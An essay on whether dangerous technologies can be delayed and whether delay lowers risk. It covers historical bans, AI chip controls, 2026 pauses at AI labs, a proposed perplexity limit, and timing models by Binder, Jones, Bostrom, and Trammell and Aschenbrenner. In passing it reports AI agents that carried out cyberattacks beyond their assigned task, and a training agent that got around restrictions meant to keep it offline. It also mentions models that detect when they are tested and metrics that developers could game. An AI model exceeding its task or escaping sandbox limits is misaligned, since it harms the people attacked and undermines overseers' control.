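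The ban on blinding lasers has lasted 31 years, and no army is known to have adopted them as a standard weapon. Low demand probably explains much of this. Lasers are cheap and common, so a need for large infrastructure doesn't explain it, but an army that used blinding lasers widely could hardly hide its victims' injuries.

Human reproductive cloning has a similar record. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, most countries condemned or banned the cloning of people. Almost thirty years later, there is still no confirmed case. Sandberg attributes this to very low demand. Infertile couples can usually use IVF or donated eggs and sperm instead. Companies do clone dogs and polo ponies for owners who will pay, which supports Sandberg's explanation.

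The bans may have added little to the delay, at least at first, because cloning was difficult. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone monkeys by the same method until late 2017. If more people had wanted cloning and found it easier, someone might have broken the bans, as He Jiankui did with the rules on gene editing. He announced the birth of edited babies in 2018, although Chinese rules already forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

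### Encryption in the 1990s

Strong encryption was in much greater demand, and a copy fit on a floppy disk. US law treated it as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export encryption programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possibilities on a network of computers.

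Stronger programs were already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991. While prosecutors were investigating whether he had broken the export rules, MIT Press published the code as a book, which people abroad could scan into a computer. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996, and the government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. Sandberg attributes the controls' failure to how easily code can be moved and to the growth of internet trade.

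The controls barely delayed anyone determined to get strong encryption, including the criminals and foreign governments that worried officials. They delayed its routine use by ordinary people outside the United States by about five years, because companies such as Netscape had to offer a weaker version abroad. This weakened security, since encryption is a protective technology. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick some browsers and websites into using the weak keys introduced for export.

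### Rules on enhancing pathogens

Very few laboratories want to make pathogens more dangerous, and most of those in the United States depend on federal money. Sandberg's pattern therefore suggests that this work should be fairly easy to restrain, but the government has struggled to settle on a rule.

A US advisory board asked journals to leave details out of two papers on the 2011 bird flu experiments, but it later changed its mind, and both papers had appeared by June 2012. On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10.

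The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a case-by-case review for work on enhanced pathogens. Reviewers considered only a handful of projects over the next few years. In 2018 they approved work at the two laboratories that had made the bird flu viruses, so those laboratories lost about four years.

The rules also left gaps because they were tied to US funding. In 2022, researchers at Boston University reported combining parts of two coronavirus variants. When officials at the National Institutes of Health asked why nobody had consulted them, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The rules do not directly bind foreign laboratories that take no American money, either.

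A broader policy, announced in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The replacement, the July 2026 policy that also bars funding for creating mirror organisms, came more than ten months after the deadline and still covered only federally supported work.

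The 2014 pause delayed some federally funded projects by three or four years, but nobody can show how much it reduced the risk of a pandemic. Few projects were affected because demand for the research was low, yet the pause was still incomplete. Officials also had trouble defining the work, because experiments that enhance a virus overlap with ordinary research on how viruses cause disease. Mirror bacteria were easier to single out, which may partly explain why researchers were apparently so quick to stop trying to create them.

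### Controlling chips and what companies do with them

Chips are the most promising material to control for AI, because they are expensive and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, tightening the rules at some points and loosening them at others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports such restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

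Nobody has said how large a lead over China the US would need before it could slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recalls asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by months, yet commentators keep describing China as about to catch up. Without an agreed target, the US may never slow down, however large its lead. Chip controls would then only hold back a rival, while the most advanced developers continued at full speed.

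Governments or companies could also limit how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define that work so that companies can't escape the limit by relabelling it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would restrict safety research, so they allow some exceptions. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI development.

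### Calls for a pause, and pauses that happened

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Companies continued working to develop it after the statement was published.

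OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after two warnings. Its AI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused its latest models intended for release for two weeks of their reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and expand monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw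 no need to slow its own work.

A wider pause followed in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the company's November report *Managing frontier AI risk*.

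Anthropic changed its position that autumn. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It first wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next generation.

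These delays are short compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 6 per cent in 11 days and 27 per cent in six weeks. A short pause can still be worthwhile if the missing safeguard takes only days to build, such as a fix for a gap in a network, but it gives little time for research into controlling AI.

Outsiders also find it hard to confirm a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

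In September, Amodei called for every frontier company to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and for companies and then governments to coordinate limits on the pace of progress. In November he argued that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. People could keep working with older models during the wait, so the rule would slow AI's contribution to its own development more than it would slow ordinary research. Amodei considers a complete halt hard to achieve and undesirable.

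### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. This would be a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

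They suggest measuring ability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it that month in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure shows how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, in material it has not seen. Its logarithm is the same quantity as the loss that developers forecast from training compute:

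*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, that means the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

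Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy, while this measure has stayed useful from GPT-2 onwards. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be. That is a reason to set a limit before models reach that range, but it also means that nobody can say which value is dangerous.

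Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in this one as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it reflects only pretraining and misses gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

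| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so this gap would be more than four doublings if the rule holds for Anthropic's version of the index.

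Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure misses gains made after pretraining. A limit on pretraining alone would have allowed nearly all the progress from GPT-4o to o3, even if GPT-4.5 had greater potential than its score suggests. Pachocki might argue that it did, because further training can bring out abilities that a better base model already has.

Kaplan also thinks the number is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he warns that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. It might, for example, omit text that resembles the test material but matters little for the abilities it wants. Even honest comparisons are difficult because companies split text into tokens differently, as the blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A model that splits the same text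 into twice as many tokens could have about half the loss per token without predicting the text any better.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models have also scored better on automated tests for misalignment, although Kaplan cautions that the models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

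He would add measures of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the biggest gap, but developers can game ordinary benchmarks too, so outside evaluators would still have to check how each company produced its scores. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

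### How far AI fits Sandberg's pattern

Training the most capable models requires large data centres and scarce chips, so AI fits Sandberg's condition about infrastructure fairly well for now. However, it is hard to see what happens inside a data centre, and rules based on computing power can miss important models. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, generally required developers to report only models above that threshold, so it would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

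The infrastructure also matters much less once a model exists. Its weights are files that people can copy, like the encryption programs of the 1990s, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A government can therefore delay new models much more easily than it can control published ones.

Few people wanted blinding lasers or cloned children, and bans on both have lasted for decades. Consumers, companies and armed forces all want more capable AI models, so those bans are weak evidence that a ban on advanced AI would last.

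No single body can decide to slow AI development everywhere. OpenAI could halt its own work within days because its managers had authority over all of it, but they have no authority over other companies. After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for pacing development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A small group of companies might still agree to a short delay while they remain clearly ahead of everyone else. Each new developer that catches up has to join, or the delay stops working.

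## Does changing the pace of technology lower the total risk?

Delaying a dangerous technology may not make the world safer, even where governments and companies can do it. Nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens already exist, and they continue to endanger people during the delay. Some of the technologies that people want to delay, above all advanced AI, might also protect against those older dangers. Several researchers have modelled this trade-off mathematically, and their advice ranges from waiting for decades to hurrying, mostly because they make different assumptions about where the risk comes from and whose interests count.

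### State risk and transition risk

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stays at *h* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*ht*). A hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year leaves about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, and 1 per cent a year leaves about 37 per cent.

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example, since every year that rivals keep missiles ready to launch brings another chance of war. Transition risk arises once, when somebody introduces a new technology. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists checked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. That worry ended with the test, when the danger of nuclear war was just beginning.

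Getting through a dangerous condition faster lowers state risk. Delaying a new technology lowers transition risk, but only if people use the time to make it safer.

### How long to wait

Suppose that superintelligent AI would end all the background danger if its introduction went well, and would destroy civilisation if it went badly. The background hazard rate is *h*. Introducing the AI after *t* years carries a risk of

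*P*(*t*) = *r* × exp(−*gt*)

where *r* is the risk of introducing it today and *g* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Civilisation has to survive both the wait and the introduction, so its chance is

exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

Waiting a little longer lowers the chance of surviving the wait at a proportional rate *h*, and raises the chance of a successful introduction at a proportional rate *gP*/(1 − *P*). It pays to wait for as long as *gP*/(1 − *P*) is larger than *h*. The best moment comes when they are equal, which gives

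*P* = *h*/(*g* + *h*) and *t* = (1/*g*) × ln(*r*(*g* + *h*)/*h*)

If this *t* is negative, waiting does not lower the total risk. The table shows the results when the risk today is 20 per cent, which gives civilisation an 80 per cent chance of survival with no delay.

| Background hazard per year | Rate of safety progress per year | Best delay | Risk at introduction | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
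| 0.1% | 10% | 30 years | 1.0% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 18 years | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84% |
| 1% | 20% | 7 years | 4.8% | 89% |

In these cases, faster safety work both shortens the best delay and lowers the total risk, so a funder who speeds it up helps people who want to hurry as well as people who want to be careful. But faster safety work doesn't always shorten the delay. With a background hazard of 1 per cent and safety progress of 4 per cent a year or less, waiting never lowers the total risk, because the background danger accumulates faster than safety work can offset it. The best delay is longest, at about eight years, when safety progress is about 12 per cent a year.

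Delaying on the basis of a wrong estimate of the background hazard can be worse than not delaying at all. If a planner assumes 0.1 per cent and waits 30 years, but the true figure is 1 per cent, civilisation's chance of survival is 73 per cent. If the planner makes the opposite mistake, assuming 1 per cent and waiting eight years when the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent instead of 96. Forecasters' estimates of such risks can differ a hundredfold, so the delays this formula gives are too uncertain to take literally.

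The best delay also depends heavily on the assumption that AI would end all the background danger. If AI would remove only part of the danger, only that part counts as *h*, because the rest continues whether people wait or not. If the background hazard is 1 per cent a year but AI would remove just a tenth of it, the best delay is 30 years instead of eight. People who expect AI to solve most of the world's other problems therefore have more reason to hurry than people who expect less from it.

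Damon Binder published this model in 2021, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls it minimalist. Binder observed that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, civilisation should eventually introduce the technology, however dangerous it remains, because waiting forever makes catastrophe certain.

Binder also considered actors who care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity does. If its hazard is 1 per cent a year, humanity's is 0.1 per cent, and safety progress is 10 per cent, the government would launch once the risk fell to 9 per cent, while humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 per cent. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could backfire by lowering the risk just enough for such a government to launch. In the simple model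 this does no harm, because the government would have launched at the same 9 per cent a few years later. The worry is sound if other countries could have used those years to prevent the launch.

### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a different problem, in which AI makes people richer but doesn't protect them from anything. He asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his main example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of use also brings a 1 per cent chance that AI ends the world (Stanford Graduate School of Business). The society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained.

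One more year of use adds 10 per cent to everyone's consumption and puts 1 per cent of all future life at risk. The society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. Jones starts from a ratio of about six, which rises as people get richer because they value life more relative to extra spending.

How soon it reaches ten depends on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. With γ at 1, the society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it stops after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

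*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar divide when the hazard rate rises with consumption up to some limit. If γ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Economists often estimate γ to be between 1 and 2, so this kind of model can justify either boldness or great caution.

Bostrom notes that the society in Jones's model tolerates far more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because the value of extra years of life declines more slowly than the value of extra purchases. In an essay that borrows Jones's title, Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to work on safety. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had failed to find the best pauses, and results from new code favoured pausing in some cases.

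The society in Jones's model faces no danger from other technologies, so it is perfectly safe once it stops using AI. That makes stopping much more attractive than it would be in a world that already has nuclear weapons.

### Why faster growth could be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop the assumption that halting technological development is safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, further development can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

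In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation has to pass through every level of technology, so if it moves faster it spends less time at each. If a dangerous stretch has a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year and takes 100 years to cross, the chance of catastrophe on the way is about 39 per cent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the crossing takes 50 years and the chance falls to about 22 per cent, even though every dangerous invention arrives sooner.

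Changing the pace of technology lowers the total risk only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. One also eventually happens if technology stands still, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

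Their reason for expecting a safer stage is that safety is a luxury, which people buy more of as they get richer. They add a planner who can sacrifice some consumption to reduce the hazard rate:

*h* = *k* × *A*ᵃ × *x*ᵇ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how fast danger grows with technology, and *b* sets how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. While people are fairly poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner accepts the growing danger. Later, extra consumption is worth less and there is a richer future to protect, so the planner spends heavily on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve. This pattern appears even if the planner cares little about distant generations, but long-term survival is possible only if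 γ is above 1.

In one illustration, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year today and rises for about another 25 years before falling. In this scenario, civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. A sudden ten-year leap forward in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

With the values used in the illustration, however, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the work, includes the objection that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and a high peak lies ahead. The illustration partly supports this. Stagnation at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year would be safer than growth for more than two centuries, though growth is safer over longer periods. Someone who cares about the next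 hundred years could therefore accept the model and still want to slow down.

### When faster steps are riskier steps

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results are much less clear for transition risk. If each discovery carries a fixed risk whenever somebody makes it, the pace doesn't change the total risk, just as six rounds of Russian roulette are equally deadly in an hour or a year. Only stopping before the dangerous discoveries would lower it. But haste may make each step more dangerous, for instance if new models arrive faster than anyone can test them.

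In this model, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *z*. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2ᶻ but halves the time each step takes, so it multiplies the total transition risk by 2ᶻ⁻¹. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers the total risk if *z* is below 1, doesn't change it if *z* equals 1, and raises it if *z* is above 1.

A good safety policy can raise that dividing line a long way, to 5 with the values of *b* and γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, because a planner who expects several risky developments at once will spend more on safety. They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it treats every safety measure as if it protected against all current risks together. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy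 for itself.

According to a passage from the 2025 paper that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes, the safest growth rate can be finite when haste adds danger, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. A positive growth rate can still be slower than the present one. Suppose that, at today's pace, the yearly hazards would add up to *U* from state risk and *V* from transition risk. If all technology moves at *s* times today's pace and *z* is 2, the total becomes

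*U*/*s* + *V* × *s*

which is smallest when *s* is the square root of *U*/*V*. If *U* is 0.05 and *V* is 0.20, the safest pace is half the present one. The chance of catastrophe is then about 18 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at today's pace and 35 per cent at double. If the two values are swapped, the safest pace is twice the present one. 2PM concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but that doesn't follow from a positive safest rate. It also takes evidence that state risk is the larger part, and forecasters who consider AI the greatest danger of the century mostly have a transition in mind.

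### Overall pace is not order

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly study what happens when all technologies speed up together, whereas differential technological development changes which ones come first. They acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. Their central result is therefore a reason to doubt general slowdowns, but it has little bearing on whether protective technologies should be developed first.

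They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. In it, danger grows with technology, but protective tools and policies improve only with time. If technology grows roughly as the square root of time, civilisation has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows roughly as time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. AI-driven progress may resemble this example more than a balanced acceleration, because AI speeds up work done on computers far more than it speeds up clinical trials or treaties.

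Changing the balance of progress in favour of safety can also raise the chance of survival more than changing the overall pace. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, a ten-year leap in all technology adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival. In the simple timing model, doubling the rate of safety progress adds about 2 points when the background hazard is 0.1 per cent, and about 5 points when it is 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models are based on different assumptions, but no government could come close to arranging a ten-year leap in all technology.

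Some writers who reject stagnation distinguish between accelerating technology, changing the order in which it is developed, and stopping it. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society would stay the same if technology did, but accepts that people who agree with this criticism can still disagree about which option to choose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if AI could transform the world soon, even several years of differential development could be quite valuable.

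### Counting only people who are alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom favours much less delay because he counts only the interests of people now alive. The main background danger to them is dying of ordinary causes, as about 170,000 people do every day. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which corresponds to a 2.5 per cent risk of death each year. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

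If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom gets a formula for the best delay that closely resembles Binder's:

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(*r*(*g* + *m*₀)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after it, 1/1,400. With a 20 per cent risk today and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay is less than four months, and people would launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. The same figures gave a 30-year delay when the only background danger was a 0.1 per cent yearly risk to civilisation.

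Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are informative, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

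Other medical progress could make it worth waiting much longer to launch superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to live that long. Caring less about the distant future also tends to lengthen the wait, because the extra centuries of life come late, but it can shorten the wait if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

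The obvious criticism is that people now alive also care about future generations, and even a modest concern for them changes the advice. Suppose people would give up a tenth of the life expectancy they could get from the best launch date to protect those generations. With the same 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, they could then wait more than ten years instead of four months, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 7 per cent.

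Average life expectancy also does not show how losses are distributed. By this measure, a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people while the rest live for centuries. Few people who might accept the gamble for themselves would impose the second outcome on others.

Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future people to later work and says that no particular policy follows from his analysis. He also recalls having shown in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future people if the delays lower existential risk. The newer calculation shows why many living people might want to hurry, but it doesn't show whether hurrying lowers existential risk.

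### Whether wealth buys safety

The argument for faster growth depends on the government spending much more on safety as people get richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, a century after society starts paying for safety, it gives up about 70 per cent of its possible consumption. Actual spending is far below that path. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or about 0.0001 per cent of its output. They think this greatly understates spending on safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters.

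There is some evidence that richer people buy more safety for themselves. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that growing wealth explains why the share of income Americans spend on health rose from about 5 per cent in 1950 to about 15 per cent in 2000. But while patients get most of the benefit of their own treatment, protection from extinction benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

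Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that current policy is far from the best available. They reply that policy would have to fail severely and for a long time before slowing technology became the safer choice. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

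*Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, reports his objection to the model that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that model, risk comes from consumption, so a rich society can become safer by consuming less. Thorstad thinks the worst risks plausibly come from the growth of technology instead, in which case the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

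In the later versions, danger grows with technology unless society gives up a larger share of its possible consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad's objection. It does answer the objection as he stated it, but the conclusion still depends on sacrifices reducing danger enough. Suppose technology doubles, with *a* (the exponent on technology) at 1 and *b* (the exponent on the share consumed) at 2. To keep danger steady, society would have to cut its consumption to 71 per cent of what is possible, which still leaves people with 41 per cent more than before. If *a* is 3, keeping danger steady leaves them with 29 per cent less than before.

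Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *b* is larger than *a*, because otherwise civilisation could avoid catastrophe only by reducing consumption towards zero. Nobody has measured either number. Aschenbrenner warned in the 2020 draft that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and the yields from research diminish quickly.

### Rivals who won't wait

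A single planner also has no competitors. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, Shulman objected that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Wealth might then fund a more dangerous arms race instead of more safety.

The simple timing model shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a rival will launch first, and considers that as bad as extinction. The developer adds this to the background hazard of 0.1 per cent and acts as if *h* were 10.1 per cent. With the usual 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, it launches at once, and civilisation's chance of survival is 80 per cent instead of 96. Even a 2.4 per cent yearly chance of losing the race removes any reason to wait.

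Researchers have modelled such races in more detail. Tan's *The Suicide Region* seeks to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. In his model, each side wants to move first, even though the harm from a failure could far exceed the money they invest. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) studies how two states' readiness to cut corners on safety depends on how close they are in technical knowledge, how much safety reduces performance and how hostile they are to each other.

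*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) partly defends the growth argument. If racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually stop once they have enough to lose, though often later than would be best for everyone. A developer with a large lead may be able to take every precaution society would want and still win.

An agreement between rivals could have a similar effect. If it cut the yearly chance of being overtaken from 10 to 1 per cent, the developer in the example would find it worthwhile to wait about seven years. As long as the rivals kept to the agreement, civilisation's chance would rise from 80 to about 89 per cent.

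## Is steering too slow for the technology it is meant to steer?

Rivals who agree to wait can lower the total risk only if they agree in time, and critics doubt that governments or companies can act fast enough. They raise one objection about knowledge and another about law.

The objection about knowledge is the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow", as David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

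The legal objection, known as the pacing problem, is that law moves more slowly than invention. In one version, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems "change incrementally". The article also quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who considers the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem.

The dilemma and the pacing problem overlap, but they need different remedies. Better forecasts would ease the dilemma but wouldn't speed up legislation. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it still wouldn't have known in the 1960s that Ufimtsev's equations were worth keeping secret.

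### How long responses take

Treaties are usually slow. According to the dates Sandberg gives, the protocol on blinding lasers took effect almost three years after its adoption. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was quicker, but chemists had published their warning 12 years before formal talks began.

Legislation can also take years. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) describes California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, as the first American bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a milder successor a year later. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU then "scrambled to modify" it for generative models.

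| Response | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | Genetic sequence to first American doses, 2020 | 11 months |
| California's law on advanced AI | First bill to signature of its successor, 2024–25 | 19 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Formal talks to taking effect, 1986–89 | 25 months |
| Blinding-laser protocol | Adoption to taking effect, 1995–98 | 33 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Proposal of the act to first application, 2021–25 | 52 months |
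| Quantum-resistant encryption | Opening of the competition to first standards, 2016–24 | 8 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Start of negotiations to taking effect, 1980–97 | 17 years |

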